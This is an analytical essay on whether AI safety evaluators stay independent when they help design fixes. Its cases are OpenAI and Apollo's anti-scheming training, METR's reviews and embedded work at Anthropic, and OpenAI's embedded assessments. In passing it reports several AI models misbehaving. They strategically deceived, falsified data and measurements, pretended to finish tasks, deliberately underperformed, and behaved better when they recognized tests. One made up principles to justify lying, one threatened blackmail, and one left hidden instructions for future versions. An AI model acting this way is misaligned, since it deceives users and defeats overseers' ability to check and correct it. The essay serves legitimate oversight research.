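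Penalizing a model whenever testers catch it might only teach it to hide its behavior better. OpenAI and Apollo instead used deliberative alignment, a method in which developers give a model written rules and train it to reason from them before it acts. The rules for this study included:

- Do not act covertly or deceive anyone strategically, even indirectly.
- Treat any instruction or pressure to do so as a violation of core policy.
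- If you are unsure whether an action breaks the rules, assume that it does.
- If you cannot follow the rules, refuse to act and raise the problem openly.
- Share your reasoning, intentions and actions with people without waiting for them to ask.

After the training, the models quoted these rules in their reasoning and applied them to unfamiliar tasks.

OpenAI did most of the training and supplied most of the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and the analysis, but it also built environments for the training, and both teams had the training and test data. To check that the models were not just repeating what they had practiced, the teams tested them on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. Different researchers had built these test environments, using different methods.

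OpenAI also ran an internal test for ordinary deception, such as the model claiming to have improved a user's code when it had not. The test was based on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT.

| What the test measured | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

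The chat test uses a different method, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the others. OpenAI did not fully understand why the improvement on this test was smaller. It also warned that rare but serious failures remained. In some of these, the trained model made up new principles to justify lying.

### How much of the improvement was test recognition

The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to find out whether the models behaved well because they recognized the tests. Removing thoughts about being tested made the models scheme more, and adding such thoughts made them scheme less. The experiment shows that thinking about a test changes what a model does, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

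The anti-scheming training also made the models think about tests more often. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that they did so in about 2% of cases before the training and about 4% after it. He thought this explained some of the improvement, but probably less than half.

A rough calculation supports him, if his figures apply to the same runs as o3's results. Suppose the trained model would have acted covertly in all of those 4% of runs if it had not noticed the test. Its rate of covert actions would then have been about 4.4%, still far below the original 13%, so recognition could account for at most about a third of the improvement.

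However, the calculation covers only verbalized awareness. In Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, signs of unverbalized awareness were about eight times as common as verbalized awareness. At that ratio, o3 would have recognized the test in roughly a third of its runs, and recognition could in principle explain the whole improvement. Mythos Preview is a different model and Anthropic used a different method, so this isn't evidence that o3 did the same, but it shows how much Hobbhahn's estimate depends on models verbalizing their awareness.

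Even when models state their awareness, it can be hard to count, because some of the reasoning was barely readable. Hobbhahn read Wiblin a passage full of repeated words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions", and said he did not know what it meant. The models also wrote like this before the anti-scheming training, which hardly changed how often they did it.

OpenAI and Apollo found that ordinary capabilities training also made a model more aware of being tested. A newer model could therefore score better on the same scheming tests without being more honest. A developer that added the anti-scheming training at the same time might wrongly credit it for the better score.

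### How far publishing the doubt answers the objection

An evaluator that reviews its own remedy may notice a flaw and not report it. But Apollo and OpenAI published experiments that weakened their own main result, which is good evidence that neither was trying to hide bad news.

However, the admission was less damaging to Apollo than it might seem. Apollo's research rests on the view that scheming is hard to detect and getting harder. In the same interview, Hobbhahn argued that researchers had only a short time left to study scheming before models learned to hide it. The finding that a remedy may partly teach models to recognize tests strengthens the case for more of Apollo's research. OpenAI had more reason to want a clean result, so its willingness to publish the doubt is stronger evidence of candor.

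Publishing known doubts also doesn't address flaws that nobody noticed. The rules forbade covert actions and the main tests counted them, so both could have missed any misconduct that the researchers overlooked when defining covert actions. Having different people build the test environments reduces this risk, but those people still tested for the behavior the rules described.

The remedy did much less well in OpenAI's chat test, which is the nearest thing in the study to a separate examination. The main tests may have exaggerated the remedy's effect. Or everyday deception may have other causes, such as a model's habit of overstating its success, that the anti-scheming rules do less to correct. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right because the chat test used a different method from the main tests. OpenAI also had a stake in the remedy, so even this test was not independent.

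The partnership produced evidence that an ordinary outside test could not have. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the models' hidden reasoning for the length of the project, and without it Apollo could not have studied the models' reasoning about being tested. But OpenAI could have given the same access to an evaluator that had no part in the training, which is the division of labor Barnes proposed in 2023. The study therefore strongly supports giving evaluators deep access, but offers much weaker support for letting them help fix the models.

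### METR's advice and its reviews

METR advises AI companies on their safety policies and also reviews their claims about risk. In the autumn of 2025, it was helping companies with their policies while it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage. By November 2026, it had published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, according to its list of updates.

This is a loose form of self-review, because METR's reviews of Anthropic judge the company's argument about particular models and dangers, not the quality of its safety policy. METR's reviews overlap more directly with its own earlier comments. A few METR staff gave informal feedback on early drafts of the 2025 sabotage report before METR formally reviewed it. During the formal review, the number of minor objections fell from 17 to 9 as Anthropic addressed many of METR's points.

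The next review gives some indication of whether this history made METR lenient. In 2025 METR had suggested that Anthropic test how well its models could tell an evaluation from real use, and that it find ways to set an upper limit on what models could do in much longer tasks. Both subjects came up again in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. They were at the center of METR's two major disagreements with Anthropic:

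- **Evaluation awareness.** METR thought the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment, and that Anthropic had not analyzed the problem in enough depth. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.
- **Limits on ability.** METR objected that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

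METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR was evidently willing to criticize Anthropic on subjects where it had already given advice. An evaluator will find it harder to criticize a developer that has followed its advice, because it must say whether its own idea worked. Anthropic did revise the report after METR's first review, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from its second review.

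METR published both reviews and listed every objection it had removed, so readers can judge whether it had good reason to remove each one. It even recommends the review of the original version (METR, 2026). METR also published original and updated versions of its next review, in May, which covered the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Publishing these documents does more to address self-review than disclosing a conflict does, because others can check the evaluator's judgment against them.

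### METR inside Anthropic

In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had started the collaboration. The exercise was separate from the pilot that led to the Frontier Risk Report, but METR used the findings in that report. METR therefore judged Anthropic's safeguards a few weeks after showing the company where they were weak. As far as is publicly known, METR did not design the fixes.

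At the time, Anthropic still had a good deal of control over what METR published about it, and the terms of the Opus 4.6 review let it veto publication altogether. But METR only reworded one minor objection, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. It had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those its own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso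 de empleado* (2026).

Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six-person team is doing, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This rule protects Anthropic's confidential information, and it also makes it harder for a METR researcher who has advised on a safeguard to influence the team's verdict on it. But the team may know that a colleague suggested the safeguard, and evaluating it would still count as self-review under the accountants' code.

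Daily contact may create a less visible problem. Anthropic's employees can share information with the METR team much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, and people naturally suggest improvements in such conversations. If an Anthropic engineer adopted a METR evaluator's passing suggestion, METR might later assess the result without readers learning where the idea came from. A public log of the METR team's recommendations, including informal ones, would let readers see which safeguards METR had influenced.

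### Apollo's second project with OpenAI

In September 2026, Apollo Research tested the automatic review system for OpenAI's Codex coding agent. Apollo says it is working with OpenAI to mitigate the vulnerabilities it found. It had earlier run a similar pilot with Anthropic.

Apollo has conflicting interests in this work. It wants to keep working with OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It also sells its own monitor, Watcher, so it could benefit if customers thought Codex's built-in protections were inadequate. Neither interest shows that Apollo's findings were wrong, but a conflict of interest can make an evaluator too harsh as well as too lenient.

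Apollo may soon have to evaluate fixes it helped to make. It says it is moving away from testing monitors from outside and will concentrate on embedded evaluations. Its team inside OpenAI is to examine whether anyone would notice a model covertly working against the company, which may depend partly on monitors. If the team examines the Codex review system, which Apollo helped to fix, the self-review objection would apply more closely than it does to anything METR is known to have done at Anthropic.

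### The UK institute as a funder

The UK's AI Security Institute works on remedies less directly, by funding outside researchers through the Alignment Project. Some of the money comes from companies whose models the Institute tests. The Institute would evaluate a remedy it had funded only if a grant holder devised a method, a developer used it in a model, and the Institute then tested that model.

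UK AISI does not certify systems as safe, so a good result on its tests is not an official approval of a method it funded. But the Institute chose the program's research priorities, and if it has misjudged which dangers matter most, the same mistake could affect both the remedies it funds and the tests it runs.

### Comparing the five cases

The table shows what part the evaluator played in each fix, what stake it had in the fix's success, and whether it later evaluated the result.

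| Case | Did the evaluator help design the fix? | Does it gain if the fix is adopted? | Does it later judge the same system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo and OpenAI's anti-scheming training | Yes. It built training environments. | Yes, in reputation. OpenAI also renewed the partnership. | Yes, within the study itself. |
| METR's policy advice and risk reviews | Partly. It advised on policies and recommended changes to Anthropic's practices. | Yes, in influence, and in demand for outside reviews. | Partly. It reviews claims about new models, not the policies. |
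| METR's work inside Anthropic | Not as far as is known. It reported weaknesses. | Slightly, in reputation. | Yes. It assessed Anthropic's monitoring in the Frontier Risk Report and now has a team inside the company. |
| Apollo's pilot with OpenAI | Yes. It is helping to address the weaknesses. | Yes, in reputation, and perhaps in experience it can use for Watcher. | Possibly, through its embedded team. |
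| The UK institute's alignment grants | Indirectly. It sets priorities and pays researchers. | Yes, in public credit for the program. | It tests models from the same companies, but no known test has covered a method it funded. |

The anti-scheming study is the only case where the answer to all three questions is clearly yes. It is also the easiest to check in one respect, because Apollo and OpenAI published figures from before and after the training. Apollo's role in the Codex pilot is similar, but there are no comparable public figures on whether the fixes worked.

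### What bias would look like

If an evaluator favored its own remedies, the bias would probably be visible in its results. A remedy might do much better on the evaluator's tests than on tests by people with no stake in it. The evaluator might be more lenient with developers it had helped than with other developers that had similar models, or than other evaluators were with the same developers. It might also drop objections between drafts even though the developer had supplied no new evidence.

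The chat test shows the kind of gap bias would produce, but its method was different, so the gap has too many other possible explanations to establish bias. Apollo's later reports on OpenAI's models show no sign of leniency. In August 2025, after the anti-scheming experiments, Apollo reported that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements and broke explicit promises, though it deceived less often than o3 (Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*). That November, it found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks and denied what it had done (Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). Apollo also judged that the model was probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming.

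These reports show that Apollo was still willing to publish unflattering findings about a partner, but not whether it would have been harsher without the partnership. To find that out, another evaluator would have to test the same models for the same behavior. Comparing Apollo's reports on different companies wouldn't answer the question, because the models differ. Two months before its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for instance, Apollo found that a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately underperformed and was strongly aware of being evaluated.

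As far as is publicly known, nobody has shown bias in any of the five cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody appears to have made the comparison most likely to reveal it.

Evaluators may also be biased toward alarm. In July 2025 researchers at the UK institute criticized many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting exaggerated interpretations. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they compared the field with 1970s research that misread chimpanzees' use of signs as language. One of the article's examples is Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which the researchers kept closing off a model's other options until it threatened to expose a user's affair. Researchers who build such tests reply that extreme cases help to identify real dangers, even if they do not show what a model will do in ordinary use.

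Exaggerating a problem matters more when the evaluator also offers a fix, because a worse starting result makes the fix look more effective. The anti-scheming study used the same tests before and after the fix, so o3's improvement did not come from switching to easier tests. But many of the scenarios were meant to bring out scheming, so the starting rate of 13% is not an estimate of how often o3 acted covertly in real use. A 97% reduction in those tests could mean a much smaller absolute benefit for people using the model.

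Hobbhahn suggested that developers could make such results more trustworthy by keeping some detection methods out of training entirely, then using them to check whether a model had merely learned to evade the others. He told Wiblin that the field was very far from having enough such methods. METR made a similar recommendation to Anthropic in 2026, proposing alignment tests that nobody would be allowed to use to improve a model.

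Reserved tests would protect better against self-review if an organization with no part in the remedy designed and kept them. For that organization to check the anti-scheming training, OpenAI would have to give it the versions of o3 from before and after the training, with access to their hidden reasoning. The organization would also need many runs. At a rate of 0.4%, a thousand runs would contain only about four covert actions, too few to learn much about which kinds of scheming remained after the training.

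## Do funding, access and staffing leave evaluators independent?

Evaluators face threats to their independence besides reviewing their own work. They depended on developers for access before any of them worked on safeguards. They also need funding, and they hire from the same small group of specialists as the companies they test.

METR provides the best evidence that ties to AI companies can affect an evaluator with no safeguard to defend. In the notes to its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this dependence had influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

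### What METR accepted in return for access

The four companies in the exercise could not veto the public report. METR considers this an improvement, because earlier agreements required it to submit some reports for approval. This time it sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies could also leave at any point before approving the use of their private information, and METR would not have announced it. They could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

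METR also held back voluntarily. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

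Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editorial caution. Letting companies withdraw unannounced is more serious because it can distort the whole sample. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst monitoring had withdrawn, METR would have published an accurate account of the other four, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that it made the industry look safer than it was. Avoiding comparisons is also a problem, because customers and regulators would want to know which companies carried the most risk.

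A reader of METR's summary commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's record partly supports this. METR worked with a developer on 19 of the 22 risk assessments it listed up to September 2026. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download. METR doesn't need permission to test those, but it can learn little about the models' training or monitoring without the developers' help.

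### What each source of money allows

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so a developer can't reward a favorable report with a bigger contract. It does accept free model access and tokens from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer unhappy with a report could therefore make METR's other research more expensive by ending that free access.

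Apollo takes the opposite approach and generally asks developers to pay the market rate. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that their field should grow to resemble larger, established industries. Apollo Research published four rules on conflicts of interest in November 2025:

- It does not accept payment that depends on the outcome of its work.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
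- Anyone with a financial interest in an organization takes no part in evaluating it.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules make it hard for a developer to buy a particular verdict. But as published, they do not limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one developer. An evaluator that relies on repeat business may soften a finding without being offered anything. The rule on grants and investments also does not stop Apollo from selling its monitor, Watcher, to a developer it evaluates.

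Apollo has had outside investors since it became a company in January 2026. The investment firm 50Y led the first round, and Apollo turned some investors away because the round was oversubscribed. Investors gain if Apollo wins and keeps customers, which could make Apollo reluctant to offend a large one. To guard against this, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. A second will join when the board grows to six, so mission directors will still hold a third of the seats, and the other directors could outvote them unless Apollo's rules give them a veto. Mission directors can still question decisions that outsiders would never hear about.

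The UK institute's public budget protects its testers from these commercial pressures. But ministers control that budget and also want businesses to adopt AI. Like METR and Apollo, the institute needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a way for developers to pay evaluators without choosing them. Each company would put a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period so that none worked with one company for too long. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that a leading company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million at a rate of 0.05%. METR had said its three research workstreams could use about $15 million in total in 2026, so one or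 two contributions might cover them.

This would protect independence more than refusing payment does, because a developer could not punish an evaluator by giving the next contract to someone else. But even a well-funded evaluator would still need the company to grant it access.

### The embedded evaluators

Developers promised evaluators much deeper access in September 2026. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which developers agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

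Apollo Research welcomed the pledges on 30 September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that embedded evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. For example, if a company claims that its monitors cover every internal use of its agents, an evaluator can disprove the claim by finding one use the monitors miss.

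CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* describes difficult negotiations over publication, in which both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open and created three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly. METR works at the highest level, with publication rights similar to those at the middle level and access close to an employee's.

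On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce as its four evaluators. The table compares the main terms at both companies.

| Evaluator | Task | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
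| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Lowest level of access | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine alignment or control, and whether anyone would notice; four months | Relevant material, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, at first | Public findings after redactions |
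| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behavior; six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Nothing on models that are only used internally; redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

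OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

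Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a harsher criticism, that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what outsiders investigate. The magazine has its own conflict of interest, because its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but several of the evaluators describe the same restrictions.

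Some of those restrictions are easier to defend than others. A company has good reason to keep trade secrets out of a public report and to start with a short pilot. It has less reason to choose which employees evaluators may question, since employees already know the secrets and the evaluators work under confidentiality agreements. If the company chooses, the evaluators might never meet an employee who knows about a problem.

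Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, as Mowshowitz reports. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's rights to describe its own limits "meta-transparency". Using these rights helps readers judge how much to trust a report, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

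Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It cannot publish the results, although METR and Apollo both regard internal use as one of the main sources of danger. But it will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee.

These limits are unrelated to evaluators building safeguards. OpenAI gives Transluce computing, equipment and a place to work, but no other payment, and Transluce's task is to judge tests it did not design. OpenAI still approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they get more access.

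### Two evaluators with commercial ties

Goodfire comes closest to combining these older ties with mitigation. OpenAI's researchers are to use Goodfire's findings to improve safety, and Goodfire's task includes debugging the training runs it monitors. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, if Goodfire might one day sell itself to OpenAI, it has a larger financial stake in the relationship than a fee alone would give it.

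Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a different kind of commercial tie to the company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

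This is hard to reconcile with the evaluators' open letter, which opposes other significant business between an embedded evaluator and the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets criteria that rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company, and also mention financial and operational dependence. Accenture may well meet such criteria, because it is a huge firm with many other clients. But a firm can have an interest in a company's success without depending on it. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, the joint business between Accenture, its parent, and Anthropic could suffer.

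### People who work on both sides

Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Koivula and Tlaie warned that evaluators who come from AI companies may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at companies they assessed. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid antagonizing it, even if the evaluator's employer takes no money from AI companies.

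The usual reply is that few other people can do the work. Someone who has helped train a frontier model knows where to look for problems and recognizes a misleading explanation sooner than a newcomer would. A permanent ban on moving between AI developers and evaluators would shrink an already small field, and many researchers might never become evaluators if doing so closed off later jobs.

Narrower rules can address much of the problem. Apollo's recusal rule covers people with shares but not people hoping for a job. A waiting period before an evaluator can join the company would address that gap. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded evaluators include "cool off periods" and disclosure of conflicts.

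People also move between evaluators. Lee Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo, now leads a team at Goodfire, and both organizations are assessing OpenAI. This is not improper, but evaluators with a shared history may share assumptions, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

Contact between evaluators and a developer's staff can also be too restricted. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it remained committed to outside assessment, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers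 are stepping into the spotlight*.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the employees shared. Whoever is right, the effect on other staff could be the same. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to volunteer bad news to an evaluator. Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee outside the approved group raises confidential research information, Apollo must stop the conversation and go through OpenAI (TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*). The employee would therefore have to accept that the company would find out.

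### How access improves evidence and strengthens ties

Evaluators have strong reasons to accept imperfect terms. OpenAI recently reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behavior from users. An evaluator with the training records could find such instructions and check whether the training had rewarded the model for leaving them.

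Time inside the company also matters. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A team that stayed for months could read more of the records itself and return to the ones that looked odd.

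Even METR's access at Anthropic has a gap if model architecture is off limits. METR's confidence in monitoring has rested partly on how models are built. Without that information, it may have to rely on its own tests, or on what Anthropic tells it, to find out whether a new design allows more hidden reasoning.

Evaluators also form loyalties during the same months inside a company. They get to know the engineers, come to understand why a deadline was tight, and may start to see a failure as the engineers see it. They also have more to lose by offending the developer. An embedded team could lose its desks, data and main research project, whereas a tester with ordinary access loses some early access to models.

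Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison helps explain the daily contact but is misleading about power, because a bank cannot remove inspectors whom the law put there, while METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

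Embedded work can also draw evaluators into mitigation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but during it the engineers may ask the evaluators whether a proposed repair would work. Evaluators who help will be reviewing partly their own work, but the repair may be worse if they refuse.

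### Whether a seller of safeguards could be an official auditor

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which will give the meaning of "independent" legal consequences. For an evaluator that also sells safeguards, independence will depend largely on whether a rule applies to its whole business or to each client separately.

A rule barring anyone who sells AI safeguards from auditing any AI developer would exclude Apollo altogether. A client-by-client rule, like the one for American accountants, would bar it only from auditing companies that bought Watcher. Under that rule, if OpenAI bought Watcher, Apollo would have to choose between selling to OpenAI and auditing it.

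The client-by-client version is the better choice while so few organizations can do the work. It keeps Apollo's expertise available and removes the worst conflict, which is Apollo certifying a product it had sold to the same company. It would also disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic as long as the two companies ran a business together. Goodfire's position at OpenAI would depend on whether a regulator counted debugging a training run as a service to the client, as it probably would under the accountants' approach.

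METR would pass such a test, since it sells nothing to developers. Yet METR is the evaluator that has described softening its own conduct to keep companies' cooperation. A rule about sales would not solve that problem. A law would have to give auditors a right to the information they need and stop companies from ending an audit because they dislike where it is heading.

Even if audits were compulsory, a developer that chooses its own auditor could look for a lenient one. Outside experts have already raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which select their own evaluators. A regulator or a common fund could choose the auditor instead. A more modest rule would require AI developers to announce promptly when an evaluator leaves before publishing its report, as public companies in the United States must do when they change auditors.
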